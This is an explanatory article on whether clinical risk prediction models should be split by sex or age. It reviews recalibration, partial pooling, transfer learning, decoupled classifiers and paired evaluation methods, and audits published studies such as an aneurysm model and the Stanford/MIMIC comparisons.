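In recalibration, a slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* uses this method to adapt a British calculator to Dutch patients.

If the global model is a regression, logit(q) equals a + b·x, so the recalibration slope βₛ multiplies every weight in b by the same factor. Recalibration can therefore turn the men's equation into the women's when lactate is the only predictor, but if sodium is added, it cannot raise one weight and lower the other. As long as βₛ is positive, recalibration also leaves patients within a stratum in the same order, so it does not change the stratum's AUROC and cannot improve a model that ranks women badly.

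If a model already ranks the patients in a subgroup acceptably, recalibrating it for that subgroup takes little data. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that fitting both the intercept and the slope generally worked better than fitting the intercept alone, both overall and across patient subgroups. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a much larger study, in which Barda and colleagues recalibrated a cardiovascular score and a fracture score, each in more than a million people. Their subgroups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had at least 5,000 members. If 1% of a subgroup of 5,000 has the outcome, there are about 50 cases, which may be enough to estimate an intercept and a slope but not to fit a separate model with 20 predictors.

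Some teams prefer to recalibrate a model once for everyone. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* did this with a falls model, for consistency and simplicity, in a cohort where 2.37% of females and 1.74% of males had the outcome. However, a shared recalibration cannot remove a difference in calibration between the sexes.

*Against reflexive recalibration* criticizes recalibrating a model without asking why it was miscalibrated. It gives the example of the Framingham coronary risk score, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The researchers who found this recalibrated the score using each population's average risk factors and incidence rates, but did not discuss why it had overestimated risk. If the cause of miscalibration is label bias, such as undiagnosed heart disease in women, recalibration builds that error into the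 model.

A correction may also work less well in a new cohort. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrating an American score improved its calibration across sex and ethnicity in one Singapore cohort, but the recalibrated score still misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women in a second cohort.

### Partial pooling

The lasso of Ollier and Viallon is one way to let weights differ between strata while holding them close together. Hierarchical regression is another. It treats each stratum's coefficient as a draw from a normal distribution around a shared value, with variance τ². For a single coefficient, the result is approximately a weighted average:

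pooled estimate = w × (the stratum's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (shared value), with w = τ²/(τ² + v)

Here v is the variance of the stratum's own estimate. In the earlier example, v was 0.002 for the group of 500 and 0.00022 for the group of 4,500. If τ² is 0.002, w is 0.5 for the small group and 0.9 for the large one, so the small group's coefficient moves halfway to the shared value and the large group's moves about a tenth of the way.

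The team also has to estimate τ², which is hard with few strata. Six age-and-sex strata give a rough idea of how much a coefficient varies. Two sexes give only one difference per predictor, so the team has to assume that τ² is the same for many predictors or choose it by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. If the cross-validation score is an average over all patients, the largest stratum mostly determines how much pooling every stratum gets. Scoring each stratum separately avoids this. Even with a good value of τ², a stratum that truly differs from the others will be pulled too far towards them, especially if it is small.

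### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network has no short list of coefficients to pool, but a team can get a similar effect by training it first on everyone, or on the largest group, and then on one stratum's patients in smaller steps. Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to a tenth of its original value for the second stage. This fine-tuning has to continue long enough to change the original model noticeably but stop before it produces an overfitted separate model. Choosing when to stop requires validation patients from the stratum itself, and a small stratum has few to set aside.

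Much of the evidence for the method comes from ancestry groups and molecular data. Gao and Cui (2020), in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities*, predicted the course of cancer from gene and protein measurements in European American and African American patients. They compared three schemes on 224 prediction tasks, in which a median of 12% of patients were African American. Mixture learning trains a blind global model, independent learning trains a separate model for each group, and transfer learning pretrains a network on the European American patients and then adapts it to the African American patients.

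| Scheme | Median AUROC, European American | Median AUROC, African American |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Independent | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Transfer | – | 0.70 |

Separate models performed much worse for the small group. Transfer learning beat the mixed model, but by a much smaller margin. Gao and Cui kept only tasks on which the mixed model had reached an AUROC of 0.65, which favors the mixed model in this comparison. They also accepted tasks with as few as five African American patients in an outcome category, so many of the individual results must be very noisy.

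Their simulations helped explain the gaps. No scheme produced a significant gap when the groups were equal in size. When the groups differed in size but had the same data distribution, the mixed model performed equally well for both groups, but the separate models did not.

Kumar and Cui simulated genetic data for 100,000 people. They varied the smaller group's share from 10% to 50% and how closely the effects of 3,000 genetic variants agreed between the groups, from unrelated to identical. With a mixed model, predictions were worse for the smaller group when its share was low and the effects differed. With separate models, the smaller group's results depended only on its share. Differences in how common the variants were had little influence under any scheme. Transfer learning narrowed the performance gaps between the groups wherever they were at least 0.01 in R², the share of variance explained.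 It helped most when the smaller group was very small, with the largest gains over mixed models when the effects were very different and over separate models when they were similar.

These experiments apply only loosely to sex and age. Datasets often include similar numbers of women and men, and the simulated gaps nearly vanish when groups are similar in size. Even then, both groups' scores may be lower than they could be. A small age band is more like the ancestry groups with little data.

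Linear models may benefit less than neural networks from starting with the large group's model. Gao and Cui (2024), in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*, tried a regression method that starts with the large group's coefficients and uses the small group's data to adjust each one. In predicting lung cancer, prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease, it did not match the improvement from fine-tuning neural networks.

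### Separate models and decoupling

To build fully separate models, a team repeats the whole process in each stratum, including filling in missing values, selecting variables and setting penalties.

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared logistic regressions on clinical datasets grouped by age and sex, and found that separate models did better on some datasets and worse on others. In the largest, with 25,366 patients in six groups, the test AUROC was 0.880 with separate models and 0.848 with a single model that included simple sex and age terms. Giving each group its own intercept left the AUROC at 0.848, which suggests that the predictors needed different weights in different groups. In the smallest dataset, with 181 patients in four groups, separate models lowered the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.817, although the test sample had only about 36 patients.

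Computer scientists call this approach decoupling. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, designed a version that works with almost any learning algorithm. It has two steps:

1. Run the algorithm on each group alone and keep several classifiers per group, each flagging a different number of people. In practice this usually means one score with several thresholds.
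2. Try every combination of one classifier per group and keep the combination with the lowest joint loss, a score that can count differences between groups as well as errors.

The joint loss must be chosen carefully, because too much weight on equality can reward making one group's predictions worse. One possible loss is (1 − λ)(e₁ + e₂) + λ|e₁ − e₂|, where e₁ and e₂ are the groups' error rates and λ is the weight on equality. With λ at 0.75 and errors of 10% and 20%, the loss is 0.15. Making the first group's predictions worse, so that both errors are 20%, lowers the loss to 0.10. Dwork and colleagues show that this cannot happen when λ is at most one half.

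For small groups, Dwork and colleagues add a form of transfer learning. Each group's classifier also learns from the other groups' patients, at a reduced weight θ. With 500 women, 4,500 men and a θ of 0.1, the men count as 450 patients when the team fits the women's model. A θ of 0 gives a separate model and a θ of 1 gives a global one, and the team chooses the value for each group by cross-validation. Dwork and colleagues tested the method with linear regression on several dozen public datasets, using an arbitrary two-valued column as the group. It improved predictions far more often than it worsened them. Without transfer learning, a single model that included the group as an input clearly beat separate models on a number of the datasets.

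*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) addresses how far to split. Its procedure starts with one blind model for everyone. It then tries dividing each current group by each attribute not yet used there, such as sex or age band, and fits a classifier to each part. It keeps the division least likely to leave any group better off with the blind model or with another group's model, and repeats until no workable division remains. This produces a series of increasingly divided arrangements, one of which might have a single model for all women and two for men, split by age.

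The procedure then checks every arrangement on held-out patients and discards any in which a different model predicts significantly better for some group. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest error in the worst-off group. The checks cover the smallest groups, such as older women, even when several of them share a model. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims for a similar guarantee for developers who have no group labels.

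The held-out check keeps a split unless there is strong evidence that it does harm, so a small stratum can be left with a worse model. Suppose six strata each have their own model, so that the procedure makes 36 comparisons. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 10% requires a p-value below about 0.003 in each comparison. In a stratum with 50 held-out patients, suppose the stratum's own model is wrong and the blind model right for eight patients, and the reverse is true for two. The stratum's error is 12 percentage points higher with its own model, but the p-value is 0.055, so the check keeps the split. Ustun and colleagues mention that one could instead require evidence that a split helps before accepting it. That seems the safer default for a young stratum with few outcomes.

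On a sleep apnoea dataset with six groups, the procedure selected only two models. For the group that gained most, accuracy was 30.8 percentage points higher than with the blind model, and no group did significantly better with another model on the test data. These results depend on an unusual classifier that minimizes the number of errors directly. When Ustun and colleagues used logistic regression instead, at least one group would have done significantly better with a different model on four of the five datasets. A hospital that wants predicted risks would also have to replace the error rate with a measure suited to probabilities.

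### Giving each group its best candidate

A simpler rule is to fit several candidate models and use, for each group, the one that predicts best for that group on validation data. In a constructed example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests, and a blind model makes 40 errors in 135 patients. Using the first test cuts the total to 25 but helps only group B, while using the second cuts it to 30 and helps only group A. Choosing the test with the lower overall error would therefore leave group A no better off, whereas letting each group have its own test cuts the total to 15.

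They also tried the rule on 2,066 intensive care patients receiving continuous dialysis, grouped by sex and race. A model of death in intensive care that included simple sex and race terms misclassified 55.5% of Black women, which is worse than random guessing. A model fitted only to Black women cut that error by more than 30 percentage points. But the test sample was a fifth of the data, or about 413 patients across all six groups, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

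The rule is prone to overfitting because a candidate can win partly by luck. Suppose three candidates are equally good for a stratum, each with a true error of 25%, and the stratum has 50 validation patients. Each measured error then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the three measurements were independent, the lowest would be, on average, about 5 points below the true error. With 2,000 patients, the gap would be less than 1 point. Candidates tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. With six strata and three candidates, the rule picks whichever of 729 possible assignments performs best on the validation sample.

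The candidates often barely differ. Vreven, Verheul and colleagues compared two versions of a breast cancer model in Dutch patients (*Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*). Calibration within subgroups differed very little, and neither version was consistently better. It then makes sense to use the simpler model for everyone, unless another is better for a stratum by clearly more than chance would explain. The team should measure final performance on patients whose data it did not use to make the choice.

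### Gaps that come from the outcome model

Some differences between groups come from how a model defines or handles the outcome, and splitting the model by group does not help with these. Ten-year risk scores are a common example. Many use the Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, and treat people who die of something else as if they had dropped out of the study. This assumes they could still have a heart attack later. Statisticians call such deaths a competing risk.

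Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that ignoring deaths from other causes either overestimates the risk of an event or leaves the estimate unchanged. They also prove that the excess, as a share of the estimate, equals the probability that someone who would otherwise have had the event dies of something else first. If a model estimates someone's risk at 12% and that probability is 25%, the correct risk is 9%. US guidelines recommend considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, from a risk of about 10%, so the error could change the person's treatment.

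The distortion is largest where other deaths are most common. Jeanselme and colleagues studied 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, who were followed for more than 20 years:

| Group | Cardiovascular disease | Death from another cause first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 at entry | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| 50 and over at entry | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| Men | 35.3% | 18.9% |
| Women | 18.9% | 16.8% |

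One study compared two versions of the same neural network, one that modelled deaths from other causes and one that ignored them. Modelling these deaths spared 1.8% of patients over 40 unnecessary treatment, but raised the share who went untreated despite being at risk by 0.2 percentage points. Ignoring these deaths caused 3.5 times as much overtreatment in men as in women.

The gain in accuracy was less clear. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, improved by 0.022 at one year in the older group but by only 0.001 at ten years, well within the variation between repeated fits. The theorem suggests that the gain should be larger at ten years, because more people die of other causes by then. Some of the one-year improvement may therefore come from how the networks happened to fit, which makes this single dataset weaker evidence than the mathematical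 argument.

A separate model for older patients, or a more flexible model, would have the same problem if the team still treated deaths as dropouts. The remedy is to predict the probability of having the event before dying of anything else. If the records follow everyone for the full ten years, ordinary logistic regression does this, as long as people who died first are counted as not having had the event. If follow-up is incomplete, the team needs a method for competing risks, such as the Fine–Gray model, which is related to the Cox model.

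## Comparing the candidates on the same patients

Candidate models are often tested on different sets of patients, so a team that wants a fair comparison has to plan it in advance.

### One hold-out, equal effort and the right comparator

Before fitting anything, the team sets aside some patients to test every candidate on later. In records like Duke's, one person can have several hospitalizations, so the team has to split the data by patient, keeping all of a person's admissions on one side. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging prediction model studies, warns that data leakage from development into testing typically makes a model look better than it is. It also calls for keeping the test patients out of model selection and tuning, so the team should use other patients to choose penalties, recalibrate models or pick each stratum's best candidate.

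Fitting separate models can also cause leakage. Suppose a team holds out a random 20% of all patients to test the global model, then draws a new 20% of all the women to test the women's model. About 80% of the women in the second hold-out were used to fit the global model. Testing the global model on them gives it an unfair advantage, but if it is tested on the first hold-out instead, the two models are tested on different women. Splitting the data once and using that split for every model avoids both problems. If the team draws 20% from each combination of stratum and outcome, the hold-out will include 20 deaths from a small stratum that has 100.

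Each candidate also needs the same tuning effort. If the team tries 50 settings for the women's model and 50 for the men's but leaves the global model on its defaults, some of the apparent gain from splitting will come from tuning.

Separate models should be compared with an aware global model, which is a single model that includes sex as a predictor. Moving from a blind model, which omits sex, to separate models lets the predictions use sex and also lets every predictor's weight differ by sex, so that comparison can't show which change helped. Suppose that among women the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.3 with a blind model, 1.0 with an aware one and 1.0 with separate models, while the AUROC is 0.78 with all three. Adding a single coefficient for sex corrects the blind model's underprediction of deaths as well as separate models do. A blind model is still worth fitting, because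 it shows how much of the gain comes from using sex at all.

Markus's *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models* nearly followed this protocol. It used Dutch primary care records to predict dementia within five years in 30,985 people and hospital readmission within 30 days in 44,938. Sex and age were among the global model's candidate predictors. Markus held out a quarter of the patients, tuned every model with the same default procedure, and reported results for women and men separately. The main omission is a confidence interval for the differences.

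### Why an overall AUROC cannot be set against a stratum's

Pairs that age alone ranks correctly raise the overall AUROC, as noted earlier, and an example shows by how much. Take two age bands of 1,000 patients each, with 20 deaths in the younger band and 200 in the older. Across both bands there are 220 deaths and 1,780 survivors, which form 391,600 pairs. Suppose a global model ranks them as follows:

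| Patient who died | Survivor | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Younger | 19,600 | 5.0% | 0.70 |
| Older | Older | 160,000 | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| Older | Younger | 196,000 | 50.1% | 0.95 |
| Younger | Older | 16,000 | 4.1% | 0.25 |

The model ranks 315,920 pairs correctly, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.81, but its AUROC within each age band is only 0.70. The overall figure is higher because half of all pairs compare an older patient who died with a younger survivor. If the older band's own model reaches 0.72, it improves on the 0.70 for those patients, but a team that compares 0.72 with 0.81 will think that splitting has failed.

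Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove the general rule that the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group AUROCs. Each of these compares patients with the outcome in one group to patients without it in the same group or another. Its weight is the first group's share of all patients with the outcome times the second group's share of all patients without it. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the formula for two groups.

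Comparing two designs by their overall AUROCs is valid if both score the same patients, but overall AUROC is an imprecise measure of discrimination within a stratum. In the example, raising the AUROC by 0.02 in both bands would raise the overall figure by only 0.009. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds in one band would also change the overall figure, even though the ranking of patients within each band would stay the same.

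In a real case from Markus's results, the overall AUROC of boosted trees for dementia fell from 0.833 with the global model to 0.808 with separate models. It fell less within each sex, from 0.833 to 0.828 among women and from 0.835 to 0.814 among men. The overall value can be lower than both within-sex values only if the AUROC is lower still for pairs of one woman and one man. The formula implies that the AUROC for these mixed pairs fell from about 0.83 to 0.79, probably because the separately fitted models did not put women's and men's risks on quite the same scale. This matters to a hospital that ranks all patients on one list, as Duke planned to, but much less to one that compares patients only with others of the same sex.

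Comparing AUROCs between groups has a related weakness. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) includes the caution that such comparisons leave out how a group's patients rank against patients in other groups. In data from the Framingham study, Kallus and Zhou fitted a logistic regression for ten-year coronary risk with an AUROC of 0.768 in each sex. Men with the outcome ranked above women without it 79.5% of the time, while women with the outcome ranked above men without it 73.7% of the time. Kallus and Zhou treat this gap as a disparity. But some gap is expected if men's risk really is higher, even when every estimate is correct, so it is worth checking calibration by sex before calling the gap a fault.

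### Paired differences

Two models that score the same patients tend to predict poorly for the same ones, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. The team draws a random sample of the stratum's held-out patients with replacement, keeping each person's predictions from both models together. It computes both AUROCs on that sample, records the difference and repeats this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues use 1,000 such bootstrap samples for the intervals around their performance figures.

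Comparing two models on the same patients takes far fewer patients than testing each on a different group. With 100 deaths and 900 survivors in the hold-out set, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.027. The difference between two such AUROCs has a standard error of 0.038 if they come from different groups of patients, but 0.017 if they come from the same patients and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. Different groups would each need five times as many patients to match that precision.

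In Markus's dementia task, separate logistic regressions lowered the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.840 in men and from 0.838 to 0.837 in women. About 90 of the held-out men developed dementia, so each of the men's AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.026. Without a paired confidence interval, we can't tell whether the men's drop of 0.009 is more than chance.

The interval treats the fitted models as fixed, so it applies only to the comparison between these particular models. Another development sample would have produced different models, and a small stratum's model would have changed the most. To compare the designs themselves, the team has to repeat the whole process, splitting the data and refitting the models each time. The repeated hold-outs share patients, so five splits provide less information than five separate studies.

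### Calibration and net benefit beside the AUROC

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. To choose between designs, the team needs all of these within each stratum, since splitting can improve one aspect of performance and worsen another. For instance, a model fitted only to a small stratum may get the average risk right but still overfit, resulting in a calibration slope below 1.

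They also sort 32 performance measures by whether they are *proper*. A measure is proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. The Brier score and the log-likelihood are proper. Classification accuracy, the share of patients the model puts on the right side of the threshold, is improper at nearly every threshold doctors would use. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated their ovarian tumour model, which had been underestimating risk, every strictly proper measure improved but accuracy got worse, so a team choosing between the two versions on accuracy would have kept the miscalibrated one.

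The Brier score is suitable for comparing models within one stratum. It depends on how common the outcome is, so a lower score in young adults than in older adults does not show which group has the better predictions.

Single-number summaries of calibration can be very misleading in small strata. The expected calibration error sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. Suppose 50 patients each have a true risk of 20%, the model predicts almost exactly that for all of them, and each bin holds five patients. Chance alone produces an average gap of 13 percentage points. With 5,000 patients in ten bins, the gap would be about 1.4 points. A small stratum will therefore look badly calibrated on this measure under any design.

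### The fair-use test

Under the fair-use standard of Suriyakumar and colleagues, no stratum should get better predictions from a blind model or under another stratum's label. Checking this requires fitting only one extra model:

1. Fit a blind model on the same development patients as the model under test.
2. For each stratum, compare the error of its own predictions with the error of the blind model's.
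3. Score the same patients as if they belonged to each of the other strata. For separate models, this means putting the women's records through the men's formula.
4. Test each comparison on the held-out patients with a one-sided bootstrap test, or with McNemar's test if the measure is accuracy.
5. Divide the significance level by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction).

With m strata, there are m comparisons against the blind model and m(m − 1) between labels, which makes 36 in total for six strata. Dividing an overall significance level of 5% equally among them leaves 0.14% for each test.

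If women get better predictions from the men's model in step 3, the women's model has probably overfitted, and the men's model was probably fitted to more patients. For age bands, the useful comparisons are between neighbouring bands. Using a formula fitted to people over 75 for a 30-year-old is extrapolation, and is unlikely to give a better prediction than the formula for the patient's own band.

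A significance test can look for either harm or benefit from giving a group its own predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they start by assuming that the group does better with its own predictions, so a significant result is evidence of harm. The inequalities they print run the other way and would make a significant result evidence of benefit. Both tests are reasonable, and Suriyakumar and colleagues allow for both uses. A significant harm may call for a new model, and a team may also want to see a significant gain before it uses a group attribute at all. For separate models, requiring a significant gain is safer because a test for harm can leave a small stratum with a worse model, as the procedure of Ustun and colleagues can.

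The test's baseline is a blind model, which does not use sex or age, so passing the test does not settle whether to split. Separate models can perform better than that baseline in every stratum and still perform worse in all of them than an aware global model, which includes sex and age as predictors. The team should add a comparison with the aware global model to the list.

### How many groups a dataset can test

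Every extra attribute multiplies the number of groups and shrinks each of them. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, worked out when this makes testing hopeless. They consider a test that must tell apart two situations: a model that uses group attributes makes at least one group worse off than a blind model would, or it improves accuracy by at least ε in every group. With d groups of m patients each, they show that any test can have an error probability of at least

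1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

in the worst case. They call testing unreliable when this exceeds 50%. For 50,000 patients and a gain of one percentage point, eight groups of 6,250 are within the limit, but 16 groups of 3,125 give 53%. A dataset of that size can therefore support at most three yes-or-no attributes. With 19 such attributes, a dataset covering everyone on Earth would be too small.

For six strata of sex and age, the formula gives a minimum of only about 6,100 held-out patients in total. Testing is hopeless with fewer than that, and a useful test needs far more. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of patients and one is truly better by one percentage point in every stratum. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a given stratum, after correcting for six comparisons, the team needs about 5,200 held-out patients there, or about 31,000 in all.

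Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extend the theory to groups of unequal size and to outcomes measured on a scale. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, the smallest group that keeps the bound on the error probability at or below v is

m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

With four groups, a one-point gain and a v of 25%, the formula requires about 16,100 patients per group. This figure is very pessimistic because the formula corresponds to two models that disagree about every patient. Real candidates usually agree about most patients. If they disagree about 5%, ε² becomes ε²/0.05 and the minimum per group falls to about 800. A team can measure the disagreement rate on its validation patients before deciding how many groups to divide the hold-out set into.

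Cornelis and colleagues audited a model that predicts from MIMIC-III intensive care records whether a patient will stay longer than three days. They compared versions with and without age band and race in four patient groups. Adding these attributes raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points across all 13,337 test patients but lowered it by 2.2 points among the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. They set the smallest worthwhile gain at 0.2 points, which is one or two patients in a group of 696. For a gain of that size, their bound on the error probability was above 40%, close to a coin toss. They conclude that a hospital in this position would probably keep the model without the group attributes.

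A team should choose its strata, its main measure and the smallest gain worth having before it looks at the hold-out data. For strata that are too small to test, the confidence interval is the most informative result to report, and a wide interval is a reason to stay with the global or partially pooled model.

### A worked audit: the aneurysm study

*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Kerr, Sen and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the more direct claims for splitting by sex. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can kill if it ruptures. It is more common in men, but women's aneurysms rupture three to four times as often. The study covers 537 patients, 159 of them women, and unlike a typical health records study, it mostly uses measurements from CT scans as inputs. The models predict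 whether an aneurysm will stay stable or become "unstable", meaning that it ruptures or surgeons repair it. Among the women, 36 aneurysms were unstable.

Kerr and colleagues fitted a general model without sex as an input, a women-only model and a men-only model, each on five random splits with 20% held out. They report that each sex-specific model had a higher maximum AUROC than the general model did for the same sex. They publish the results of all five splits, call the work a proof of concept and say a larger dataset might change the findings.

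The headline compares the best of five splits with the best of five others. Averaging the published figures gives a smaller advantage, though it still favours splitting:

| Patients | Model | Best AUROC | Mean AUROC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women-only | 0.946 | 0.868 | 81.9% |
| Women | General | 0.838 | 0.802 | 85.6% |
| Men | Men-only | 0.890 | 0.822 | 72.8% |
| Men | General | 0.775 | 0.720 | 72.2% |

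For women, the gap in AUROC shrinks from 0.108 to 0.066, and the general model has the higher mean accuracy. The accuracy figures deserve little weight, however, because calling every man's aneurysm stable would be right for 82.8% of the men in the cohort, well above either model's mean accuracy for men.

The hold-outs are also very small. Each contains a fifth of the women, or about 31 people, of whom about seven have unstable aneurysms. At an AUROC of 0.80, that gives a standard error of about 0.11, so a single split provides almost no evidence about a difference of 0.066. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but even if the five hold-outs had contained entirely different patients, which is a generous assumption, the difference between the means would have a standard error of about 0.06 for women and 0.05 for men. The women's difference of 0.066 would then be about one standard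 error and the men's difference of 0.102 about two, so the evidence for a men-only model is stronger than the evidence for a women-only one.

The accuracies also show that the models were not tested on the same patients. The women-only model's five figures are 87.1% (twice), 83.9%, 77.4% and 74.2%, which correspond to 27, 27, 26, 24 and 23 correct predictions out of 31. The general model's figures for women match 29 of 34, 25 of 29, 31 of 35, 30 of 37 and 26 of 30, and none of them fits a denominator of 31. The men's figures fit the number of patients left in a hold-out set of 107 every time, so this reading is hard to doubt. The women-only model was therefore always tested on 31 women and the general model on between 29 and 37, and some of the difference between them comes from which women happened to be in each group.

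The general model's AUROCs are also hard to reconcile. Its mean is 0.858 for everyone, but 0.802 for women and 0.720 for men. In the cohort, 44% of the pairs of one unstable and one stable aneurysm come from a woman and a man. Even if the model ranked all of these pairs correctly, the overall AUROC would be only 0.851. An unusual mix of patients in the hold-outs could explain the remaining difference of 0.007, but the model is unlikely to rank every mixed-sex pair correctly when it misranks many same-sex pairs.

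Kerr and colleagues also fitted a general model to equal numbers of women and men. In the table for that experiment, the original general model has practically the same overall AUROCs as before, but its mean for women is 0.669 instead of 0.802. The equal-numbers model averages 0.780 for women, which is clearly better than 0.669 but slightly worse than 0.802.

Some of the gain might also have come from leaving sex out of the general model. Surgeons had repaired 31 of the 36 unstable aneurysms in women, and US guidelines recommend repair at a diameter of 5.0 cm in women and 5.5 cm in men. The outcome therefore partly reflects a threshold that differs by sex, and adding sex as an input to the general model might have been enough to capture that difference. Kerr and colleagues did not fit such a model, and they report neither calibration nor confidence intervals.

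Cross-validation could give a more precise comparison from the same data. Every woman would get one prediction from each design, made by models fitted without her data. The comparison would then include all 36 unstable and 123 stable aneurysms, and the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 would fall from 0.11 to about 0.05. The standard error of the paired difference between the designs would be about 0.03, if their AUROC estimates were as closely correlated as in the earlier example.

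## Results across several hospital databases and outcomes

The aneurysm study covers one disease, so it cannot show how often separate models help. Two 2022 studies compared the designs over many prediction tasks, and their results appear to conflict. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, found that separate models rarely beat a global one. Suriyakumar and colleagues found large gains for some groups and large losses for others. Both studies used the same cohort of intensive care patients but got opposite results on it.

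### Five tasks in three databases

Pfohl and colleagues used the records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, 21,139 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III (from one Boston hospital), and 30,680 in eICU (from intensive care units across the United States). The Stanford models predicted, at admission, death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, and readmission within 30 days. The models for the other two databases used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. For each task, the researchers divided patients by age into six bands, by sex, and by race or ethnicity, but never by two of these at once.

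Their global model was an aware one, with inputs that included sex, race, ethnicity, age in five-year steps, and earlier diagnoses, drugs and tests at Stanford, and sex, age and hourly measurements in intensive care. Most of the models were neural networks with one or three hidden layers of 128 or 256 units, which is enough to learn many interactions between age and the other inputs. The team tuned every design over a grid of settings and also tried logistic regression for the separate models. It then tested all the designs on the same held-out quarter of patients and calculated paired confidence intervals. The comparison is therefore fair to separate models and, if anything, slightly favors them.

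The global model for death in hospital at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.827 overall, but it ranked some groups much better than others:

| Group | Patients | Deaths (approximate) | AUROC of the global model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 120,677 | 1,960 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Men | 91,455 | 2,520 | 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| 18 to 30 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| 30 to 45 | 47,177 | 290 | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
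| 45 to 55 | 28,847 | 520 | 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| 55 to 65 | 37,717 | 950 | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| 65 to 75 | 38,555 | 1,120 | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| 75 to 90 | 35,206 | 1,440 | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

The gap between the sexes is uncertain because the men's interval reaches as high as the women's. The gaps between age bands are clearer. Fitting separate models did not raise the AUROC in either sex or in any age band, including patients over 75, for whom the single model's AUROC was only 0.73.

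In Pfohl and colleagues' study, separate models improved calibration in two age bands. They narrowed the average gap between predicted risks and a fitted curve of observed risks by 0.30 percentage points at ages 18 to 30 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.52) and by 0.27 points at ages 30 to 45 (0.16 to 0.44). At ages 18 to 30, the global model's average gap was 0.63 points, nearly as large as the 0.69% death rate, and separate models roughly halved it.

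Chance could explain one of these improvements. Thirteen groups and three measures give 39 intervals for this task, and about one would show a false improvement if splitting made no difference. Two improvements in neighbouring age bands, one of them well clear of zero, are harder to attribute to chance. Recalibrating the global model within each age band is simpler and might have worked as well, but the team did not try it.

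On the other four tasks, the global model was again the best choice for nearly every group. Separate models for age bands or racial groups improved overall calibration for predicting long stays but not log-loss, which reflects both calibration and ranking. No alternative outperformed the global model for predicting readmission. In both intensive care databases, the global model performed best overall and in each group.

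These results do not prove that the designs are equivalent. The held-out quarter of the Stanford data contained only about 43 deaths among patients aged 18 to 30, and the AUROC interval for that band is 0.16 wide, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The smallest age band in MIMIC-III had 873 patients and about 49 deaths in total. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise, and add that separate models might help more with simpler models, smaller cohorts or very unequal groups.

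### Methods that target the worst-off group

The same study tested ways of helping the worst-off group without training a separate model for it. Distributionally robust optimization trains one model while repeatedly raising the weight of the groups with the largest error. A simpler method trains the model in the usual way but picks the settings and stopping point that give the best result for the worst-off group.

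Neither method generally improved on the ordinary global model. Robust optimization narrowed the calibration gap at ages 75 to 90 by 0.37 percentage points, but it made predictions worse when the groups were age bands, particularly for younger patients. Choosing settings by the worst group's AUROC raised the AUROC for women by 0.007 (the interval barely excludes zero) but made overall calibration worse.

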